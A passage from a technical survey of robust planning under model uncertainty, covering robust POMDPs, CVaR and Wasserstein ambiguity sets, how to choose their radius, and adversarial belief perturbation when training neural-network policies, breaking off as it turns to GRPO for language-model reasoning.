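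Each set of timing rules corresponds to a different partially observable stochastic game, in which two players act with incomplete information. Bovy and colleagues represent permanent choices by including them in the game's state once the adversary has made them. They prove that the game has an equilibrium for any finite number of steps but leave open whether it has one over an infinite horizon with discounting.

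In their 2025 work on multi-environment problems, Bovy and colleagues represent a fixed, hidden environment with a game in which only the adversary's first move has any effect. The adversary uses that move to pick the starting state, which includes the environment. The agent doesn't see the move and can learn about it only from later observations.

*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, where the adversary sees each action and then chooses new transition probabilities. Its goals include reaching a target and avoiding a bad state for ever. For each state and action, the ambiguity set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. In the equivalent game, each corner is one of the adversary's moves, and the adversary can produce any point in the polytope by randomising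 over these moves. Latha and colleagues also convert games of this kind back into robust POMDPs, so any method or hardness result for one applies to the other.

When the adversary moves at every step and the agent has partial information, no algorithm can always decide whether the agent can reach a target with at least a given probability. If both sides have full information, the same question is in NP and coNP. The undecidability already exists for ordinary POMDPs, which have no adversary, so the adversary's repeated moves don't cause it. But a problem with a fixed hidden environment has additional structure, which Bordais and Raskin use to approximate its robust value. Replacing it with a general robust POMDP loses that structure and also makes the agent's policy more cautious.

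### Matching the timing to the error

When only the prior is wrong, the adversary should move once, before the episode. For example, a survey may have underestimated how common aggressive drivers are. This mistake stays the same throughout the episode, and the car's observations of a particular driver gradually reduce its effect. An adversary that moved at every step would discourage the car from gathering the evidence it needs. If the adversary moves only once, however, the agent must plan for the whole episode at the start, because it can't use the step-by-step equation to solve for each belief separately.

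A drifting environment falls between these extremes. An adversary that chooses at every step without seeing the action can represent wind or changes in demand, but a rectangular set also lets it jump from one end of its range to the other. If the weights can change by at most 0.05 between the obstacles, the delivery robot's guaranteed probability of success is 0.475, compared with 0.488 for constant weights and 0.436 for weights that change freely. In a longer problem, the adversary's last choice limits its next one, so it becomes part of the state. The agent usually can't observe that choice, so a realistic limit on drift makes planning much harder.

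A rectangular set best suits a repeated attack, because the attacker can choose a new action after each observation. Suppose an opponent sees the signal and can sometimes switch the environment before the agent bets, so that the signal is right only half the time. An agent that planned for one wrong prior would calculate a guarantee of 0.7 and follow the signal, but it would get 0.5, less than the 0.6 from playing safe. Whether the attacker also sees the agent's current action depends on its access. Someone who falsifies a sensor reading must do so before the agent acts, while another driver can react to what the car has just done.

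Even Xu and colleagues' equation isn't cautious enough if the attacker can alter the agent's stored belief. It assumes that each update starts from an unperturbed belief, but such an attacker can make errors build up from one step to the next, as in the last column of the signal table.

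## How large the ambiguity set should be

The examples so far used radii such as 0.1 and 0.2 without justifying them, although the radius can determine what the agent does. If the adversary moves once, the car at the intersection edges forward at a radius of 0.14 and waits at 0.16. A designer can base the radius on how much bad outcomes matter, or on evidence about how wrong the belief could be.

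### Conditional value at risk

An agent that cares about bad outcomes can maximise its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. If $q_u(Z)$ is the $u$-quantile of the return $Z$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha q_u(Z)\,du.$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is the expected return, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the lowest possible return.

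Suppose 20% of oncoming drivers are aggressive and the car turns at once. The worst half of its outcomes consists of the 20% that are crashes (return −2) and 30% that are safe turns (return 2). The CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ is therefore $(0.2\times(-2)+0.3\times 2)/0.5=0.4$.

An adversary who may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$ produces the same number:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}[\xi Z]\quad\text{such that}\quad 0\le\xi\le\tfrac1\alpha,\;\;\mathbb{E}[\xi]=1.$$

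At $\alpha=0.5$ the adversary doubles the probability of a crash to 0.4, and the expected return falls to $0.4\times(-2)+0.6\times2=0.4$. The adversary lowers the expected return the most by multiplying the probabilities of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes by $1/\alpha$ and the rest by zero, so the expected return equals the average over that fraction.

So $\alpha$ can express either a preference for safety or a limit on how wrong the probabilities may be. Rigter suggests letting patients choose between an aggressive and a gentle treatment according to their own outlook on the risks, which settles that preference. The limit has to come from data, because a patient's choice doesn't show whether a side effect might be twice as common as the doctor thinks.

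The limit is relative, unlike a limit on total variation. At $\alpha=0.5$, an environment's probability can rise from 0.01 only to 0.02, while a total variation radius of 0.1 would let it reach 0.11. An outcome with zero probability stays at zero, as Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. Because no probability can grow by a factor of more than $1/\alpha$, the adversary's shift is at most $1-\alpha$ in total variation and $-\ln\alpha$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Letting the adversary choose any distribution in the Kullback–Leibler ball of radius $-\ln\alpha$ gives a more conservative risk measure, the entropic value at risk.

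### One budget for the prior and the transitions

A return can be bad because the agent is in a bad environment or because it has bad luck in a good one. A car that edges forward crashes in 8% of episodes (a return of −2.1), ends up waiting in 28% (a return of 0.9), and turns safely in 64% (a return of 1.9).

Suppose $\alpha=0.6$. If the designer applies CVaR only to the expected return in each environment, the adversary can raise the probability of an aggressive driver from 0.2 to 0.33. Edging forward is then worth 1.03, slightly more than waiting, which is worth 1. If the designer applies CVaR to the whole return, edging forward is worth 0.9, so the car waits.

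Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to the whole return. They show that the adversary then has one budget, which it splits multiplicatively between the prior and the transitions. If $\delta(m)$ is the factor by which it changes the probability of environment $m$, and $\xi_m$ the factor for each transition in that environment, then every possible history must satisfy

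$$\delta(m)\,\xi_m(s_0,a_0,s_1)\cdots\xi_m(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)\le\frac1\alpha.$$

In the left turn, the budget is $1/0.6\approx1.67$. The adversary uses all of it to make aggressive drivers more common, so it cannot also make them behave worse. The share of cautious drivers falls by a factor of 0.83, so the adversary can also double the probability that a cautious driver speeds up, from 0.2 to 0.4. The product of these two factors is again 1.67, and the value of edging forward is $\tfrac13\times(-0.3)+\tfrac23\times1.5=0.9$.

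For planning, Rigter and colleagues turn this into a game in which the adversary reweights the next states after each action and carries the remaining budget forward. If it doubles the probability of a state, it has half as much budget left once the agent gets there. The adversary can therefore act at every step but, unlike in the equation of Xu and colleagues, it doesn't get a fresh radius each time. The planner searches the tree of possible futures and uses Bayesian optimisation to find damaging reweightings.

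In the first test, an agent starts with 10 units of money and may bet up to 10 units in each of six rounds. It doesn't know the probability of winning, but its prior has a mean of 10/11. In the second test, a car crosses a road network without knowing how long each type of road takes. Rigter and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes per method.

| Test | Planner | Mean of worst 3% | Mean of worst 20% | Mean of all episodes |
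|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | $\alpha=0.03$ | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Betting | $\alpha=0.2$ | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| Betting | No adversary | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 |
| Driving | $\alpha=0.03$ | 23.51 | 25.41 | 29.56 |
| Driving | $\alpha=0.2$ | 18.91 | 27.76 | 38.33 |
| Driving | No adversary | 5.56 | 21.46 | 50.16 |

At $\alpha=0.03$ the betting agent gave up 49 units on average to protect the 10 it already had. At $\alpha=0.2$ it gave up 12.5 on average to improve the worst fifth of episodes by 3, a gain of only about two standard errors. The driving results are clearer, with a loss of 11.8 on average and a gain of 6.3 in the worst fifth.

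A planner that replaced the unknown winning probability with its average lost all its money in the worst 3% of betting episodes, even though it also used $\alpha=0.03$. Six straight losses have a probability of about one in 1.8 million under the averaged model but 1.9% under the prior, because a few of the possible games are almost always lost.

The simulator drew each environment from the agent's own prior, so the agent was never tested with a wrong prior. The adversarial form of CVaR partly covers that case. Apart from sampling error, 27.76 is also the lowest expected return the driving policy can have if errors in the prior and the transitions together multiply no history's probability by more than five.

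Rigter and colleagues also state that solving their game gives the policy with the best CVaR. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, say their one-step counterexample refutes this claim, among others. In the counterexample, $\alpha=0.5$ and an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, a risky action gives a reward of −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise, and a safe action gives 0. The second state gives 10. The safe action has a CVaR of 0 and the risky one −14, but the equation that tracks the remaining budget gives a value of 4. The two actions tie under the adversary's choice that produces this value, so the agent may pick the risky one.

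The equation fails because it lets the agent respond to the remaining budget, which reveals how the adversary has used the rest. In the true problem, the adversary responds to the agent's policy. The formula for a fixed policy is still correct, and the error does not affect the returns in the table, which come from simulated episodes. Godbout and Durand also prove that in some problems, no single policy that takes the remaining budget as input is optimal for every starting $\alpha$. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk.

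### Reweighting a short list of environments

*Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Sharma, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) applies CVaR only to the choice among a finite list of environments. The adversary picks a belief with $b(m)\le\hat b(m)/\alpha$, and the agent responds with a policy that can still learn during the episode. In the left-turn example, the car switches from edging forward to waiting when $\alpha$ falls below $0.2/0.35\approx0.57$.

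One of their arguments for this adversary is that any belief is wrong, since only one environment is real. But an accurate forecast of a 20% chance isn't wrong when the event happens, and the same argument would equally support assuming the worst environment. Their stronger argument is that priors often come from small experiments or an expert's guess, while the agent may know the probabilities within each environment quite well.

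The planner finds the solution by fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly computes its best response to the other's average past behaviour. The adversary computes its response by solving a linear program. The adversary's latest belief can keep jumping between extremes while its average belief settles, as happened in a test with $\alpha=0.25$. Sharma and colleagues prove that one version of the planner converges. A faster version has no such proof but reached similar values.

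The experiment was a bandit with two pulls and two possible environments, which had prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Two of the four actions, a safe test and a risky test, reveal the environment with certainty. The safe test pays −0.1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while the risky test pays 0.5 and −0.5. After either test, the agent knows the environment and can earn 0.6 on average with its second pull.

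| First pull | Return in first environment | Return in second environment | Expected return under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe test | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Risky test | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

The other two actions are worse first pulls under this prior. The risky test remains best until $\alpha$ falls to about 0.73, where the adversary can raise the probability of the second environment from 0.4 to 0.545. For smaller $\alpha$, the maximin policy uses the safe test ten times out of eleven and the risky one otherwise, which guarantees about 0.555 in either environment. This is 0.145 less than the risky test's expected value under the original prior. The agent still explores, but it loses less if the second environment is more common than the prior assumes.

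Reducing $\alpha$ further, even to zero, changes nothing, because the ambiguity set already contains the worst-case belief. The designer therefore only needs to know whether $\alpha$ is above or below 0.73. When a problem has few such thresholds, finding them is often easier than justifying a precise radius.

A larger test simulated a patient whose health ran from 0 (death) to 19 and started at 3. There were three treatments and 15 possible response profiles, one with a prior probability of 0.25 and the others with about 0.054 each. At $\alpha=0.2$ the adversary can raise one of the rarer profiles to 0.27, and at $\alpha=0.6$ only to 0.09. Sharma and colleagues evaluated the policies as the true distribution moved away from the prior. The policy with no adversary did best under the prior but deteriorated quickly. The $\alpha=0.2$ policy was much less sensitive but had a lower return under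 the prior, while the $\alpha=0.6$ policy gave some protection and gave up only a little return. A common shortcut that penalises low rewards exponentially did worse across the whole range.

### Setting the radius from data

Suppose the car's designer has observed 100 drivers, of whom 20 were aggressive. A 95% confidence interval for the share of aggressive drivers extends about 0.08 on either side of 0.2. Because 0.08 is below the threshold of 0.15, the car edges forward. With only 25 observations and the same share, the interval extends about 0.16 on either side, which is above the threshold, so the car waits.

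A Bayesian version uses a credible set, which contains the unknown parameter with a chosen posterior probability. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025) recomputes such a set as observations arrive and shrinks it over time to help keep the controller stable. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) starts with every candidate threat type at each location and drops candidates as sensor data make them implausible. The remaining candidates determine which transition models the adversary may use.

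How fast the set shrinks with more data depends on what the designer assumes about the form of the distribution. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) sets a Wasserstein radius of $L\,q_{1-\delta}$, where $q_{1-\delta}$ is the posterior quantile of the distance between the true parameters and their estimate, and $L$ converts that distance into one between distributions. This radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ observations, so four times as much data halves it. Without an assumption about the distribution's form, the radius shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/K}$ in $K$ dimensions. With $K=25$, halving it would take about 34 million times as much data. The smaller radius is useful in practice, but according to the paper it does not certify robustness, because it depends on the accuracy of the posterior.

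Even with a sound statistical method, the designer must decide how often the set may fail to contain the true distribution. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) derives a bound on how far the robust policy falls short of the optimal one. For a fixed amount of data, a smaller radius gives a tighter bound but less confidence that the bound holds.

### A radius that follows the agent's uncertainty

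Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, tie the radius to how undecided the agent is at each moment. They measure this by the entropy of its belief,

$$\mathcal H(b)=-\sum_m b(m)\ln b(m),$$

which is zero when the agent is certain and $\ln M$ when $M$ environments are equally likely. At each step, the adversary may choose any next-state distribution within a Wasserstein distance of $\beta\mathcal H(b)$ from the average $\sum_m b(m)P_m(\cdot\mid s,a)$. The designer chooses $\beta$, so the rule determines how caution changes with evidence but not its overall level.

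The resulting value $V$ lies between two others:

$$V_{\text{fixed}}(s,b)\;\le\;V(s,b)\;\le\;\sum_m b(m)\,V_m^{*}(s).$$

The lower bound, on the left, keeps the radius at its maximum, $\beta\ln M$, which gives the adversary at least as many choices. The upper bound assumes that the agent learns the environment before it acts and faces no adversary. Both bounds apply to the calculated value. They don't guarantee the return in the true environment, because its transition probabilities usually lie outside the set unless the agent is nearly certain.

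Value iteration converges if, whatever the agent and the adversary do, the episode ends within $n$ steps with at least some probability $\eta>0$. Each round then multiplies a weighted error by at most $1-\eta/n$, which is 0.95 for $n=10$ and $\eta=0.5$. For its value to approach that of an agent that knows the environment, the agent must also keep trying actions whose results differ between environments. If every step provides enough evidence, the gap between the two values shrinks at a rate of $\log t/t$. But a cautious agent may avoid the informative actions, and then it may not learn enough to become less cautious.

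Ganguly and Křetínský illustrate the rule with a bridge. Sprinting across costs 1 and crawling costs 20. Reaching the far side pays 100 and falling pays −1000. In benign conditions both actions succeed, while in adversarial conditions a sprinting agent falls and a crawling one is still safe. Let $c$ be the agent's confidence that conditions are benign. With $\beta=1$ and a distance of 1 between the far side and the fall, the robust values are

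$$Q(\text{sprint})=-1001+1100\max\{0,\,c-\mathcal H\},\qquad Q(\text{crawl})=80-1100\,\mathcal H.$$

At the switching point, the entropy terms cancel, leaving $1100c=1081$, so the agent sprints once its confidence $c$ exceeds $1081/1100\approx0.983$. An agent with no adversary sprints when $1100c-1001$ exceeds 80, which gives the same threshold.

| Confidence | Sprint, no adversary | Crawl, no adversary | Sprint, robust | Crawl, robust | Choice of both agents |
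|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −451 | 80 | −1001 | −682 | Crawl |
| 0.85 | −66 | 80 | −531 | −385 | Crawl |
| 0.983 | 80 | 80 | −16 | −16 | Tie |
| 0.99 | 88 | 80 | 26 | 18 | Sprint |

Robustness lowers the values here without changing the action. Ganguly and Křetínský note that the switch between actions doesn't depend on $\beta$ because both actions incur the same penalty. For crawling, that penalty represents a fall that can't happen in either environment. At a confidence of 0.5, the agent values crawling at −682, although crawling returns 80 in both environments.

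An adversary that could change only the belief could not change the value of crawling. If it could reduce $c$ by up to $\mathcal H(c)$, the agent would sprint only above a confidence of about 0.998, instead of the ordinary threshold of 0.983. Between these two thresholds, the agent would give up some expected return to protect against a wrong belief.

For an action with two possible outcomes a distance $D$ apart, Ganguly and Křetínský prove that their adversary is equivalent to CVaR. If the worse outcome has a nominal probability of $q>0$, and the radius is small enough for the adversary not to make it certain, the matching level is

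$$\alpha=\frac{q}{q+\beta\mathcal H(b)/D}.$$

With $q=0.1$ and $\beta\mathcal H(b)/D=0.1$, the level $\alpha$ is 0.5. The level depends on $q$, so two actions at the same belief can have different levels. Crawling has $q=0$, and no positive $\alpha$ reproduces its penalty, because a CVaR adversary can't raise a probability from zero.

### Outcomes with zero nominal probability

A Kullback–Leibler adversary also cannot give probability to an outcome that the nominal model rules out, because the divergence would be infinite. A Wasserstein adversary can, because its limit depends only on how much probability it moves and how far. Ganguly and Křetínský compare adversaries with a radius of 0.25 in a problem where the nominal model rules out a catastrophe and the nominal value is 57.5.

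| Distance | Lowest expected value | Probability moved to the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | −345.0 | 0.40 |
| Total variation | −217.5 | 0.25 |
| Kullback–Leibler | −3.4 | 0.00 |

In their numbers, both the Wasserstein and total variation adversaries reach the catastrophe, although their caption says that only the Wasserstein adversary does. The Wasserstein adversary moves more probability because some of that probability travels a distance of less than 1. Measuring distance in other units could reverse the order of the first two rows.

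A companion paper, *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026), raises the loss from a disaster with zero nominal probability from 50 to 1,000. The entropic value at risk doesn't change, while the Wasserstein version rises by 807.5. The rise is 0.85 per unit of added loss, so the Wasserstein adversary must be giving the disaster a probability of about 85%. This adversary can account for a disaster that the nominal model rules out, but few designers would want a planner to give it so much weight.

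The Kullback–Leibler problem is also less severe when the nominal probability is tiny but not zero. With a radius of 0.25, the adversary can raise a probability of one in a million to about 2.7%. If the designer swaps the two distributions in the divergence formula, the same radius lets the adversary give about 22% to an outcome with zero nominal probability.

The adversary should be able to add an outcome that has zero probability in every environment if the designer overlooked it, but not if it is impossible. For example, a designer who forgot about distracted drivers would leave out the crashes they cause, so the adversary should be able to add them. But if a crawling agent really can't fall, adding a fall only makes a safe action look dangerous.

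### When the belief is confident and wrong

Ganguly and Křetínský prefer a Wasserstein set partly because a Kullback–Leibler adversary may be unable to represent a disaster just when the agent is overconfident. But their own radius also approaches zero as the belief becomes certain, even if the belief is wrong, because entropy measures how spread out a belief is, not how accurate it is.

Suppose the agent at the bridge starts with a confidence of 0.9 that conditions are benign, then makes one observation that is twice as likely if they are. Its confidence should rise to 0.947. But the observation comes from ten nearly identical video frames, and the agent treats them as independent. This double counting raises its confidence to 0.9999 and lowers the entropy to about 0.001, which removes the protection against the error. The agent therefore sprints, for an expected return of 41 instead of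 the 80 it would get by crawling.

The remedy is to correct the update, for instance by counting the ten frames as one observation. A fixed radius on the belief would not solve the problem. The radius would have to be about 0.017 to stop the agent from sprinting at a confidence of 0.9999, and at that radius the agent would never sprint, even if it were certain.

The same problem can occur when the true environment is not on the list. The belief may concentrate on the candidate that resembles it most, and the entropy and the width of a credible set then shrink even though that candidate is wrong. A method that permanently discards implausible candidates may also discard the true environment and be unable to recover.

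The existing tests provide little evidence about such cases. In the companion paper, Ganguly and Křetínský simulated 4,000 flights of a drone through a canyon with uncertain wind. Their planner was about as safe as one with a permanently large radius and earned more. It was hardly safer than an ordinary Bayesian planner, which was already cautious because its belief was accurate and the penalty for a crash was so large. They expect their planner to reduce failures measurably when the belief is miscalibrated. That may be true if the belief is too vague or only moderately overconfident, but their rule provides less protection as the belief becomes more overconfident.

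Another of their examples is a five-state corridor with a possible storm. The gap between the robust value and the value for an agent who knows the weather falls from 8.4 at even odds to 4.4 at 95% confidence in calm weather. They call this gap the "price of robustness", but part of it comes from not knowing the weather, which lowers a Bayesian agent's value too.

### Choosing the radius after deployment

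An agent's returns are evidence about the right radius that doesn't depend on how confident the agent is. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta et al., 2022) trains several policies, each to minimise worst-case regret for a different radius, with the radii starting at zero. Each policy can adapt to a new environment over several episodes. Once deployed, the agent uses Thompson sampling, which tries all the policies but increasingly favours those that have produced the highest returns.

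They analyse the cost of a wrong radius in a search problem where the training goals lie mostly in one region. If the environments can shift by $\rho$ and the agent trained for $\rho'$, both in total variation, its extra regret under some allowed shift is at least proportional to

$$c+\frac1c-2,\qquad c\approx\sqrt{\rho/\rho'}$$

when both radii are small but much larger than the share of training goals outside that region. This factor is 0.12 if the radius is wrong by a factor of two, 0.5 for a factor of four and 2.25 for a factor of sixteen. A radius that is too large costs about as much as one that is too small by the same factor. A designer who doubles the radius from one policy to the next therefore always has one that is wrong by less than a factor of two, provided that the true shift lies within the range. The symmetry comes from the search problem, where the only cost is time. On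 the bridge, too much caution costs 19 and too little can cost 1,081.

Ajay and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, including a four-legged robot walking to a hidden target and a robot arm pushing a block. The method had 250 blocks of episodes to choose a policy, and three standard learning methods had the same number for further training. Ajay and colleagues' method matched or beat the other three on the original distribution of environments, and its advantage grew as the test environments differed more from the training ones. Choosing the radius during use also worked better than fixing an intermediate one in advance or always using the largest, which did worse when the shift was small. In these tasks, a larger radius made the robot explore more widely, not move more cautiously.

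The method requires a task that the agent can repeat many times and a shift that stays the same throughout. It also evaluates policies by their average return, so it can miss rare disasters. Suppose a policy with too small a radius causes a crash in one block out of 1,000. Even if the agent uses that policy for all 250 blocks, there is a 78% chance that no crash occurs, and the agent would then have no reason to choose a more cautious policy.

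## Training neural-network policies against worst-case beliefs and weights

The bandit and left-turn problems are small enough to solve by hand. A simulated robot has too many states for that, so engineers train a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters, to estimate values or choose actions. Xu and colleagues give their networks the state and the belief over groups as inputs, and an adversary shifts that belief during training.

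### Collecting episodes with a belief tracker

Each training episode follows the same steps:

1. The simulator draws a group and then an environment from that group, and hides both from the policy.
2. The belief starts with equal probabilities for all groups.
3. At each step, the policy receives the state and the belief and chooses an action.
4. A belief tracker updates the belief, and the algorithm stores the states, the action, the reward and the beliefs before and after the step.

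In the experiments, the tracker infers the group from noisy labels, not from the robot's movements. The program makes each label by reading the true group and sometimes replacing it with a random one. It then applies Bayes' rule with a likelihood of $l$ for the labelled group and $(1-l)/(Z-1)$ for each of the others, where $Z$ is the number of groups. With two groups and $l=0.8$, each label multiplies the odds of the labelled group by four. Starting from even odds, three correct labels and one wrong one therefore give odds of 16 to 1, a belief of 94% in the right group.

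This tracker lets Xu and colleagues control exactly how inaccurate the belief is. But the labels arrive at the same rate whatever the agent does, so the agent never has to give up reward for information. With such a tracker, a car at the intersection would learn as much by standing still as by edging forward.

### Searching for a bad belief

When a policy has a known return in each group, the adversary can find the worst belief directly by moving probability from the best group to the worst. A network's output need not be linear in the belief, so Xu and colleagues search for a bad belief with the fast gradient sign method, a technique for finding small changes to an image that fool a classifier. They adapt it to keep the probabilities summing to one. The algorithm picks a group $i$ at random and changes every other group's probability by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that should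 lower the value. Group $i$ receives whatever probability is left:

$$p_j\leftarrow p_j-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial p_j}\Big)\;\;\text{for } j\ne i,\qquad p_i\leftarrow 1-\sum_{j\ne i}p_j.$$

The search takes up to 50 steps of 0.02 in two of the tests and up to 10 steps of 0.1 in the third. The rule printed in the paper probably contains two slips. It has a plus sign before $\alpha$, which would raise the value, and it subtracts the other probabilities from the old $p_i$ instead of from 1, so the new probabilities would not sum to 1. The printed rule also omits whatever step keeps the probabilities non-negative and within the radius.

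The corrected rule can still move in the wrong direction, because lowering $p_j$ also raises $p_i$, which the derivative with respect to $p_j$ ignores. Suppose there are two equally likely groups and the value is $10p_1+2p_2$. Both derivatives are positive, so the rule always lowers $p_j$ and raises $p_i$. A step of 0.02 reduces the value from 6 to 5.84 if $i$ is the second group, but increases it to 6.16 if $i$ is the first. Using the sign of $\partial V/\partial p_j-\partial V/\partial p_i$ instead would fix this. Xu and colleagues note in the published version that the training algorithms do not depend on a particular attack, so a better search could replace this one.

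### Perturbed targets and advantages

In Q-learning, a network $Q(b,s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ with belief $b$. Training moves each estimate towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. GDR-DQN, the Q-learning version of the method by Xu and colleagues, evaluates the next state at the worst belief near the stored belief $b'$:

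$$y=r+\gamma\min_{p:\,D(p,b')\le\rho}\;\max_a Q(p,s',a).$$

This is the target in standard Q-learning notation. The paper's formula omits $\gamma$ and sums over all actions, whereas Q-learning uses only the best or the chosen one. GDR-SAC applies the same perturbation to an actor–critic method, in which one network (the critic) estimates values and another (the actor) chooses actions.

The third version, GDR-PPO, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that the return was higher than the value network predicted. GDR-PPO subtracts a penalty for sensitivity to the belief:

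$$\hat A_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}r_{t'}-V(b_t,s_t)-\Big[V(b_t,s_t)-\min_{p:\,D(p,b_t)\le\rho}V(p,s_t)\Big].$$

The penalty in brackets is meant to discourage trajectories on which a wrong belief would be harmful, but it depends only on the current state and belief, so it is the same for every action. If two equally likely actions have advantages of 1 and −1, a penalty of 0.5 changes them to 0.5 and −1.5. The first action is still better by 2, and the policy's average update does not change. The penalty can affect training indirectly, because PPO limits large updates and the limit works differently for positive and negative advantages. To discourage an action that leads to a sensitive state, the penalty would have to apply to the next state, as it does in the Q-learning version.

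### Shifting the world and shifting the input

The formal objective shifts the group probabilities, but the code shifts only the belief passed to the value network. Rewards and next states still come from the unperturbed simulator.

The three-action bandit shows how much this matters. Action $a_0$ gives a reward of 22 in $m_0$ and 0 in $m_1$, $a_1$ gives 5 in both, and $a_2$ gives 0 in $m_0$ and 11 in $m_1$. The nominal probability of $m_0$ is 0.4. An agent that trusts its belief plays $a_0$ when it assigns $m_0$ a probability above one third and $a_2$ when that probability is below one third. The adversary may shift one of three things by up to 0.2.

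| What the adversary shifts | What happens in the worst case | Expected return or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of $m_0$ | The agent plays $a_0$ when the probability is 0.2 | 4.4 |
| Belief the policy receives | The agent plays $a_2$ when the probability is 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Belief the value network receives | The network estimates the best return at a belief of one third | 7.33 |

The last row assumes that the network learned from episodes in which the belief was accurate, so its output approximates the upper envelope $V^*(p)$. Only a mixture of $a_0$ and $a_2$ can guarantee the lowest value of this envelope. A Q-learning agent plays only $a_0$, the action with the highest value at its nominal belief, which guarantees only 4.4.

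The perturbation in GDR-DQN also affects only the value of the next state. The original two-action bandit ends after one action, so the target is just the reward. The network learns that $a_0$ is worth 8.8 at a belief of 0.4, and the agent plays $a_0$ at every radius, even though the maximin action is $a_1$ if the adversary can shift the environment probabilities by 0.2. The algorithm would therefore not reproduce the difference between grouped and ungrouped adversaries in the paper's example.

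In longer problems, the perturbed target lowers the estimated value of situations where the best return depends strongly on the belief. This gives the agent a reason to avoid those situations, which may be a useful heuristic but doesn't solve the maximin problem.

### Tests on a lander, a running robot and a football game

Xu and colleagues tested GDR-DQN on LunarLander, where the spacecraft's controls may be swapped, and GDR-SAC on HalfCheetah, where the running robot has a failed joint. They tested GDR-PPO in Google Research Football, where three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. The football environments form two groups, each with two environments that differ in skill level. In one group, midfielders attack and a centre-back defends, and a good plan is to pass to the wing before shooting. In the other, the player types are reversed, and running straight into the penalty area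 works better.

They compared these methods with five alternatives:

- training with the true group label instead of a belief;
- training with the tracked belief but no adversary;
- an ungrouped adversary that shifts the probabilities of single environments;
- a policy that receives no belief;
- an adversary that perturbs the state instead of the belief.

Xu and colleagues ran each method five times and report the results as curves. The grouped adversary gave higher final returns than the ungrouped one in all three tests. The ungrouped adversary made training very unstable for the lander and the running robot, but in football it only lowered the final return. Perturbing the state prevented learning in all three tests. The grouped method did about as well as training on the true label for the lander, slightly worse in football and better for the running robot. Xu and colleagues suggest that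 the perturbations helped the robot's training escape a poor local optimum.

They then made the tracker's labels less reliable and tested the best policy from each method. The grouped method was consistently the most robust in football and on the running robot. On the lander, it beat the label-trained policy when the noise was high and the ungrouped method when the noise was low, but large penalties for crashing made the results variable. Policies trained on noisy beliefs without an adversary were little more robust than those trained on true labels, which suggests that the adversary helped. Its effect is harder to explain in football, because the penalty in GDR-PPO, as printed, largely cancels out.

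On the running robot, increasing the grouped adversary's radius to 0.2 improved robustness, but training tended to become unstable at 0.25 and above. The paper is inconsistent about the ungrouped adversary. According to the main text, training was unstable even at a radius of 0.05, but according to the appendix, runs at 0.01 and 0.05 did not crash. At 0.2, the ungrouped runs crashed even after the longest period of ordinary training.

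### Instability and caution

Xu and colleagues prove that the grouped value is at least as high as the ungrouped one once each adversary has found its worst case. The theorem does not cover whether training converges, so the unstable runs do not support it, although Xu and colleagues interpret them that way. According to the appendix, the successful ungrouped runs settled at a non-negative return, which suggests that the others ended below zero. A running robot could earn about zero in every environment by standing still, and a policy that is optimal against an adversary would do at least that well, so those other runs failed to find even a cautious optimum.

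One possible cause is that the ungrouped adversary used beliefs that the network had never seen. The tracker estimates only the six group probabilities, then divides each equally among the group's three environments to get the 18 probabilities that the ungrouped network receives. The adversary can make these shares unequal, and the network's estimates may be unreliable for such inputs. Taking the minimum favours estimates that are too low, and these errors accumulate because each target depends on the next estimate. With $\gamma=0.99$, lowering every next value by 1 eventually lowers the estimated return by 99.

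The search also makes larger changes when it has more probabilities to adjust. Before any limit applies, a step of 0.02 on each of 17 environments can move 0.34 of probability to the remaining one, while the same step on five groups can move 0.10. A better test of grouping would use a tracker that also learns about environments within a group, and would make the two adversaries' shifts equal in total variation.

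The experiments use only 4 or 18 environments, and the agent knows the groups in advance. They add random errors to the labels instead of choosing the worst belief within a radius, and they never change how often the groups occur. The results therefore support robustness to one kind of tracking error, but not to the wrong group frequencies that the formal objective describes.

### Reweighting reasoning problems for language models

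Adversaries can also reweight training tasks when nothing about the environment is hidden. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, train language models on mathematics problems. Their starting point is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. If answer $j$ has reward $r_j$, its advantage is

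$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

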